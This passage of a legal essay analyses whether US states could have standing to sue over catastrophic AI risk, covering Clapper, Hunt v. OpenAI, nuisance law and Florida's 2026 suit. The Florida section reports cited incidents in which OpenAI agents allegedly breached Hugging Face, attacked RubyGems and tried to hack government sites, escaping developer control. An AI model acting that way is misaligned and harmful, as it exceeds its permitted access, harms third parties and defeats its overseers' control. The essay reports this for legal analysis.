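Bradley and Young (2024), in *Standing and Probabilistic Injury*, reach a similar conclusion through different reasoning. They write that Article III contains no standard for how probable an injury must be, so judges should ask who ought to decide whether a given probability is enough. The probability also depends on how a court describes the injury. If someone's private data leaks, identity theft may be unlikely, but the person has already been exposed to the risk of it. Bradley and Young would look to the statute or other law behind the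 claim to define the injury. They would leave concerns about timing to the rules on remedies and to ripeness, a separate doctrine that lets a court decline a case brought too early.

They also read *Clapper* narrowly, as a case about whether the government's policy would reach the plaintiffs at all. In the invented example, everyone in the state is exposed, and only the outcome is uncertain. A state could use this distinction to argue that *Clapper* does not control its case.

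Their approach works best when Congress has passed a statute about the risk, because the statute shows what Congress considered an injury. Without a statute, the approach mostly postpones the difficulty, since a judge who lets the case proceed still has to decide whether a 1 per cent chance of disaster justifies an injunction.

### Plutonium and particle accelerators

Courts have heard a few suits over feared catastrophes, and the plaintiffs lost all of them. Johnson (2016) describes two of the disputes in detail in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, but he deliberately omits standing from his analysis.

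In 1997 NASA launched the Cassini probe to Saturn with 72.3 pounds of plutonium as a power source. Two years later the probe was to swing past Earth at 42,300 miles an hour, and critics feared it would burn up in the atmosphere. NASA put the chance at less than one in a million. Its figures implied about 5,000 cancer deaths if the accident happened, while outside scientists' estimates ranged from 200,000 to 40 million.

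Opponents of the launch sued in Hawaii under the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before starting them. The judge found that NASA had done the required study and said that the court could not second-guess the agency's expertise. The judge therefore did not need to decide whether the launch was too dangerous.

Cassini passed Earth safely in August 1999. NASA had put the chance of an accident caused by software errors at 3 in a trillion. Within weeks of the flyby, NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter, which burned up at Mars because some of its software used English units instead of metric ones.

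The second dispute concerned a collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. Some physicists thought it barely conceivable that the collider would produce a "strangelet", a particle that could convert all the matter it touched into strange matter and eventually consume the Earth. Walter Wagner sued in San Francisco in 1999 and in New York in 2000, but neither court examined the risk. The government invoked its immunity from suit in the first case, and the second court dismissed his suit on procedural grounds because of the first.

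The laboratory's own safety panel had ruled out a disaster on theoretical grounds. It also offered a check based on the moon, which has survived billions of years of similar collisions with cosmic rays. The physicist Adrian Kent calculated that one version of this check showed only that the risk was no greater than 1 in 10,000, a margin the panel had called "comfortable". After Kent's criticism the panel revised the limit to 1 in 100,000 and dropped the word. These were upper limits, and the real risk could have been zero. But Johnson notes that American regulators often act on a one-in-a-million chance of killing a single person.

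Johnson concludes that agencies should not be the only judges of the risks they create, because their staff enjoy the benefits of an experiment while everyone shares the danger. He wants courts to review such decisions without deferring to the agency.

Wagner's next case did fail for lack of standing. He sued the Department of Energy and others over the Large Hadron Collider in Europe, arguing that the government should have prepared an environmental impact statement. In *Sancho v. US Department of Energy* (2010), the Ninth Circuit held that he had alleged at most "potential adverse consequences", and that a speculative fear was not an injury even for a plaintiff asserting a procedural right. He also failed to show traceability and redressability, because a European organisation owned and ran the collider and the United States was only an observer on its council.

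*Sancho* is an unpublished decision, so it does not bind later courts, and a state with expert witnesses would be a stronger plaintiff than Wagner. But the ruling shows that a court can dismiss a claim about a catastrophe that has never happened without estimating its probability. The judges' second ground would matter if a state sued the federal government over AI systems that someone else builds.

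### What a state could prove about AI

In 2007 the U.S. Supreme Court could rely on measurements and climate science that EPA had not contested. A state suing over AI in 2026 would have three main kinds of evidence, and a defendant would probably contest all of them.

In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment was 5 per cent. A different group was asked about the same outcome resulting from a failure to control AI, and their median was 10 per cent, even though a narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one that includes it. A defence lawyer would use this inconsistency to argue that the answers are guesses, a weakness that the cancer estimates of 2006 did not have.

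Developers' own warnings are harder for an AI company to dismiss. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. This would help a state show that it did not invent the danger. But the statement gives no probability and does not connect the danger to a particular product or missing regulation.

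Government evaluations come closest to the measurements in *Massachusetts v. EPA*. Bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute test whether models can carry out cyberattacks or assist with biological weapons. These tests can establish that a system has a dangerous ability. To connect that ability to a catastrophe, a state would also have to show that somebody is likely to misuse the system or that it is likely to escape control, and that other safeguards would fail. The *Clapper* majority distrusted this kind of chain of possibilities.

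Disputes over probability mattered less in 2007 because Massachusetts had already lost some land, even if Chief Justice Roberts was right about the sea-level models. A state suing over AI would have no such loss, so it would need the probability estimate to prove its injury and a second estimate, of how much the rule would reduce the risk, to prove redressability.

In the invented example, suppose the defendant's expert puts the risk at 0.001 per cent and agrees that the rule would cut it by a tenth. The expected saving falls from 7,000 lives to seven, and the reduction in each resident's risk falls to one in a million. That figure lies between the cancer risks that the D.C. Circuit accepted and the one it first rejected. The expert might also argue that the rule would not reduce the risk, because it would push development towards less careful companies abroad. Public Citizen lost in 2008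 because it left out this kind of offsetting effect, even though it had decades of accident statistics to work with.

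## Whom could a state sue over AI, and what would it have to show?

Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer and AI safety advocate in Hawaii, has already relied on *Massachusetts v. EPA* in a suit over the dangers of AI. He sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in May 2025 and represented himself. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed his complaint in *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc.* (2025). Because Hunt was a private citizen, the decision does not settle how a state would fare, but it shows which objections a state would meet.

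### Hunt v. OpenAI

Hunt accused OpenAI of releasing increasingly capable systems while cutting back its safety measures. He made five claims under Hawaii law. One was public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public. Another relied on the public trust doctrine, under which Hawaii must protect its natural resources. The rest alleged defective design, negligent design and failure to warn. He sought an injunction to keep OpenAI's products out of Hawaii until the company could demonstrate comprehensive safety measures. He wrote in Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* that OpenAI had itself called for these measures.

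The judge held on 17 September 2025 that Hunt lacked standing, and gave several reasons. Nearly every harm in the complaint was something that "could" or "may" happen, such as AI disrupting professional jobs and tourism or misrepresenting Hawaiian culture. The judge found these harms too vague to be concrete and too speculative to be "certainly impending". That is the stricter of the two tests in *Clapper*, and the judge did not discuss the other, "substantial risk". Hunt had also cited AI experts and OpenAI's own leaders warning of extreme danger, but the judge did not consider whether a small chance of mass death could be an injury.

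Hunt had also failed to show that AI would affect him differently from other people in Hawaii. He replied that he had special expertise, which he said was enough in Hawaii's state courts, but the judge answered that federal courts are stricter.

The last ground was redressability. OpenAI pointed out that an injunction would still let rival companies offer comparable systems in Hawaii. Hunt cited *Massachusetts v. EPA* for the principle that relief against a major contributor is enough. The judge called that case "easily distinguishable" because Congress had given Massachusetts a procedural right and Hunt had none.

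The opinion also quoted *Cousart v. OpenAI* (2024), in which a federal court in California dismissed a complaint partly about AI's risks to humanity and told the plaintiffs that "they are in a court of law, not a town hall meeting".

The judge let Hunt amend every claim except the one based on the public trust, which concerns the duties of governments, not private companies. Hunt filed a new complaint and asked again for an injunction. On 9 October the judge ordered OpenAI to respond (Mealey's, *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order*, 2025). OpenAI repeated that the harms were speculative and that an injunction would not cure them (Mealey's, *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man's Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction*, 2025). No later ruling appears to have been published.

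### Would a state have done better?

A state would have a good answer to the objection that Hunt was no different from his neighbours, because in a *parens patriae* suit it represents all of them and must, under *Snapp*, show harm to a substantial part of its population. *Mellon* would not bar the suit, since it protects only the federal government from such suits. A cautious state would also claim a loss of its own, such as the cost of repairing its computer systems after an AI-enabled attack, in case the court sided with Chief Justice Roberts on quasi-sovereign interests.

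Suing as a state does not make the harm less speculative. A state could hire better experts than Hunt had and plead a specific danger instead of a list of social changes, but a judge could still find the chain of events between a new model and a catastrophe too speculative under *Clapper*.

The problem of rival companies also remains, and for catastrophic risk it is worse than the judge's opinion suggests. Keeping ChatGPT out of Hawaii might protect jobs there from ChatGPT, but it would do very little to protect Hawaii from an engineered pandemic that started in another state. To reduce that risk, an injunction would have to restrict AI development wherever it happens, and even an order against every American developer would not restrict foreign ones.

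Justice Stevens accepted partial relief as sufficient in 2007, and a state would quote him. But cutting one country's car emissions reliably lowers the world total, whereas if one AI company stops, a competitor may build an equally dangerous system a few months later, and the total risk may hardly change. The state could reply that fewer companies working at the frontier means fewer chances of a disaster, or that a delay gives safety research time to catch up. Both replies are plausible, but a court would want evidence.

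The remaining obstacle is that a state would have no statute giving it a procedural right. The judge did not mention special solicitude, presumably because Hunt was not a state, so a state could argue that its status makes up for the missing right. But in Massachusetts v. EPA, Stevens relied on the state's status and its procedural right together.

### A federal agency

The closest parallel to the 2007 case would be a suit against a federal agency for failing to regulate AI. Federal law may explain why no legal scholar appears to have proposed one in print. Massachusetts relied on the EPA's duty under the Clean Air Act, but no federal statute gives an agency a comparable duty to protect the public from advanced AI.

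A state could fall back on the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make decisions. It lets any interested person petition an agency for a new rule, and courts can usually review a refusal. The state would argue that this is a procedural right too.

The agency would probably answer that Congress had never given it power over AI development. EPA made a similar argument and lost because the Clean Air Act defines "air pollutant" so broadly, but a definition that broad would be harder to find for AI. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court said that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress before it decides questions of great economic and political significance. That requirement would almost certainly apply to a decision about which AI systems companies may build.

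Courts are also reluctant to make agencies act. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), environmental groups argued that the government was failing to protect wild land in Utah from off-road vehicles. The Supreme Court held unanimously that a court can compel only a discrete action that the law requires the agency to take. Under that rule, a state could not sue an agency for a general failure to keep the public safe from AI. Even in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), Justice Stevens described judicial review of a refusal to make rules as "extremely limited".

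Congress could change this, but two Senate bills from September 2025 would not have done so as introduced. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers to put their most advanced systems through a testing programme at the Department of Energy, but it would not let a state sue because the department tested a system badly. The AI LEAD Act would let state attorneys general sue companies, but not agencies, over defective AI products.

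A bill modelled on the Clean Air Act would need to include a duty to regulate AI systems that endanger the public and a right to challenge a refusal to do so. Even then, the state would have to show a concrete injury, because Congress cannot waive that requirement when it creates a right to sue. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Court held that people whose credit files wrongly flagged them as possible terrorists could not sue for damages if the credit agency had never sent the files to anyone.

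### A company in federal court

Hunt could sue in federal court because he and OpenAI were citizens of different states. A state cannot use that rule because the law does not treat it as a citizen of any state, so it needs a claim under federal law. There is no federal AI statute for it to enforce, so it would probably turn to the federal common law of nuisance, which is judge-made law about pollution that crosses state borders. *Georgia v. Tennessee Copper* is one of its founding cases.

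In *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011), several states, New York City and three land trusts sued four private power companies and the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority over their greenhouse gas emissions. The five defendants emitted about 650 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, which the plaintiffs put at 2.5 per cent of all human emissions. The plaintiffs wanted a court to cap those emissions and then reduce them every year for at least a decade.

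The Supreme Court divided four to four on standing. Justice Sotomayor took no part because she had sat on the appeals court panel that heard the case. Four Justices thought that at least some of the plaintiffs had standing under *Massachusetts v. EPA*. The other four thought none did, either because they still agreed with the 2007 dissent or because they saw the earlier case as distinguishable. A tie leaves the lower court's ruling in place without setting a precedent, so the suit survived that stage. The Court has never decided whether a state can rely on the 2007 ruling for standing to sue a private company.

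The states then lost unanimously on another ground. Justice Ginsburg wrote that the Clean Air Act had displaced the federal common law on carbon dioxide emissions by giving EPA authority to regulate them, even though EPA had not yet set limits for existing power plants. She added that judges lack an agency's scientific and economic resources and cannot commission studies or invite public comment before setting a standard.

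There is no federal AI statute to displace the common law, which helps the state here. But courts have mostly confined this kind of nuisance to air and water pollution, and a judge would have to extend it to a technology whose worst effects nobody has seen. Ginsburg's point about expertise would weigh against extending it. If Congress passed an AI safety law, that law might well end the nuisance claim, as the Clean Air Act ended the one in the 2011 case.

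A state can also ask to sue directly in the Supreme Court, as Georgia did in 1907, but the Court can refuse. In 1971 it refused to let Ohio sue chemical companies for putting mercury into Lake Erie, partly because the scientific questions were complex and partly because Ohio could use its own courts.

### A company in state court

Ohio's alternative is the most promising for a state worried about AI. Article III binds only federal courts, so each state decides who may sue in its own courts. Attorneys general commonly have statutory power to bring nuisance and consumer protection cases for the public, and the state may not have to prove any injury of its own. It still has to prove that the company broke the law and that an injunction is justified, which raises many of the same problems.

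State courts disagree about how far public nuisance extends beyond land and pollution. In 2017 a California appeals court held paint companies liable for having promoted lead paint for use inside homes decades earlier. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, ruling that nuisance law does not cover the marketing and sale of lawful products. OpenAI would rely on the Oklahoma decision.

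A court can stop a nuisance before it does any damage, but it usually requires strong evidence that the damage is coming. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), the Illinois Supreme Court ordered a company to close a chemical waste site and remove the waste, although nobody had yet been hurt. Experts had testified that the ground above an old coal mine would subside and release the chemicals, and that some of them could react and explode. The court thought harm was highly probable. A state that could show only a 1 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe would have to persuade a court that the much greater harm justified accepting a much lower probability.

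### Florida's suit against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a state court in Highlands County on 1 June 2026. The *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) makes ten claims. Four are under the state's law on deceptive and unfair trade practices, and the others include negligence, defective design and public nuisance.

Almost all the harm the complaint describes has already happened. It alleges that ChatGPT told a student how to operate a handgun minutes before he killed two people at Florida State University, and that it encouraged other users to kill themselves. It also alleges that teenagers have become addicted to the chatbot and that OpenAI collected young children's data without their parents' consent.

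The complaint mentions human extinction only briefly. It quotes Altman's 2015 remarks about AI ending the world, and its design defect claim lists extinction among the dangers OpenAI knew about when it released ChatGPT. The next paragraph begins "More immediately" and returns to suicide, violence and addiction. The complaint uses extinction to help show that the company was reckless and that the product's risks outweighed its benefits. It mainly asks for damages, civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, and injunctions against collecting children's data and misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks, and it does not ask for any order aimed specifically at preventing a catastrophe.

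Florida disclaimed any claim under federal law. The case still went to federal court, before Judge Aileen Cannon, and Florida asked her to return it to state court, as Breckenridge (2026) reported in *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*. A federal judge had sent it back by mid-September, according to Dickerson (2026) in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*. The dispute over which court should hear the case matters for other states because a company that can move a case into federal court can also raise Article III objections there.

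On 28 September Florida requested a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and to keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT (Stan 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). The motion cited a series of incidents in which OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had misbehaved, including a breach at the AI company Hugging Face, an attack on the coding service RubyGems and attempts to hack US government websites. The state says some of these incidents happened without OpenAI's knowledge (Sutton 2026, *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT, cites harm to minors*).

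This seems to be the closest any state has come to suing over AI catastrophic risk. The incidents give Florida evidence, which Hunt lacked, that AI systems have already escaped their developer's control. They do not show how likely a catastrophe is, but a judge does not have to decide that if the incidents themselves are serious enough to justify an order.

The motion also argues that OpenAI has publicly supported restrictions of this kind: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." That support is awkward for the company, but supporting a new law doesn't amount to admitting a breach of an existing one. To get a temporary injunction in Florida, the state must normally show a substantial likelihood of winning the case, irreparable harm, the lack of another adequate remedy and a benefit to the public. OpenAI could object that an order against developing new models goes far beyond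 a complaint about what ChatGPT did to its users. No ruling had been reported by early December.

Florida also wants damages, which the law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed using to reduce catastrophic risk. His *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that courts should hold developers strictly liable and award punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. The aim is to make companies pay for the risk of catastrophes that nobody could sue over afterwards.

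### State safety laws and pre-emption

An attorney general has an easier task if the state legislature has already set rules for AI developers. California did this in 2025 with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The largest developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Only the attorney general can sue to enforce the developers' duties, and the penalty can reach $1 million per violation. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, the same year.

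Under a law like this, the attorney general can prove a violation by showing that a company failed to publish its plan, without having to estimate how likely its models are to cause harm. But a company that publishes a plan and follows it has met that duty even if its models are dangerous, so these laws are better at producing information than at stopping a risky project. The incident reports could later become evidence in a nuisance suit.

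The main threat to all the state-court routes is federal pre-emption, the rule that valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked for draft legislation to override many of them. An executive order cannot pre-empt state law by itself, so an act of Congress is the greater danger to the states. Whether it blocked nuisance suits as well as state safety laws would depend on its wording. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a federal ban on additional state "requirements" for certain medical devices also blocked ordinary negligence claims.

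The federal government has already tried to stop states from suing oil companies over climate change. It sued Hawaii on 30 April 2025 to prevent such a case, but Hawaii sued BP and others the next day. In April 2026 a federal judge dismissed the government's suit because the United States lacked standing (U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii, *USA vs. State of Hawaii Climate Change Lawsuit Order to Dismiss*, 2026). A similar suit against Michigan failed for the same reason, but the government sued Minnesota in May, and Maryland's highest court has rejected climate claims brought there (Jones Day, *Federal Court Dismisses Government's Attempt to Block Hawaii's Climate Change Lawsuit*, 2026). An AI company sued in a state court could likewise argue that one state's judges should not set policy for a worldwide industry.
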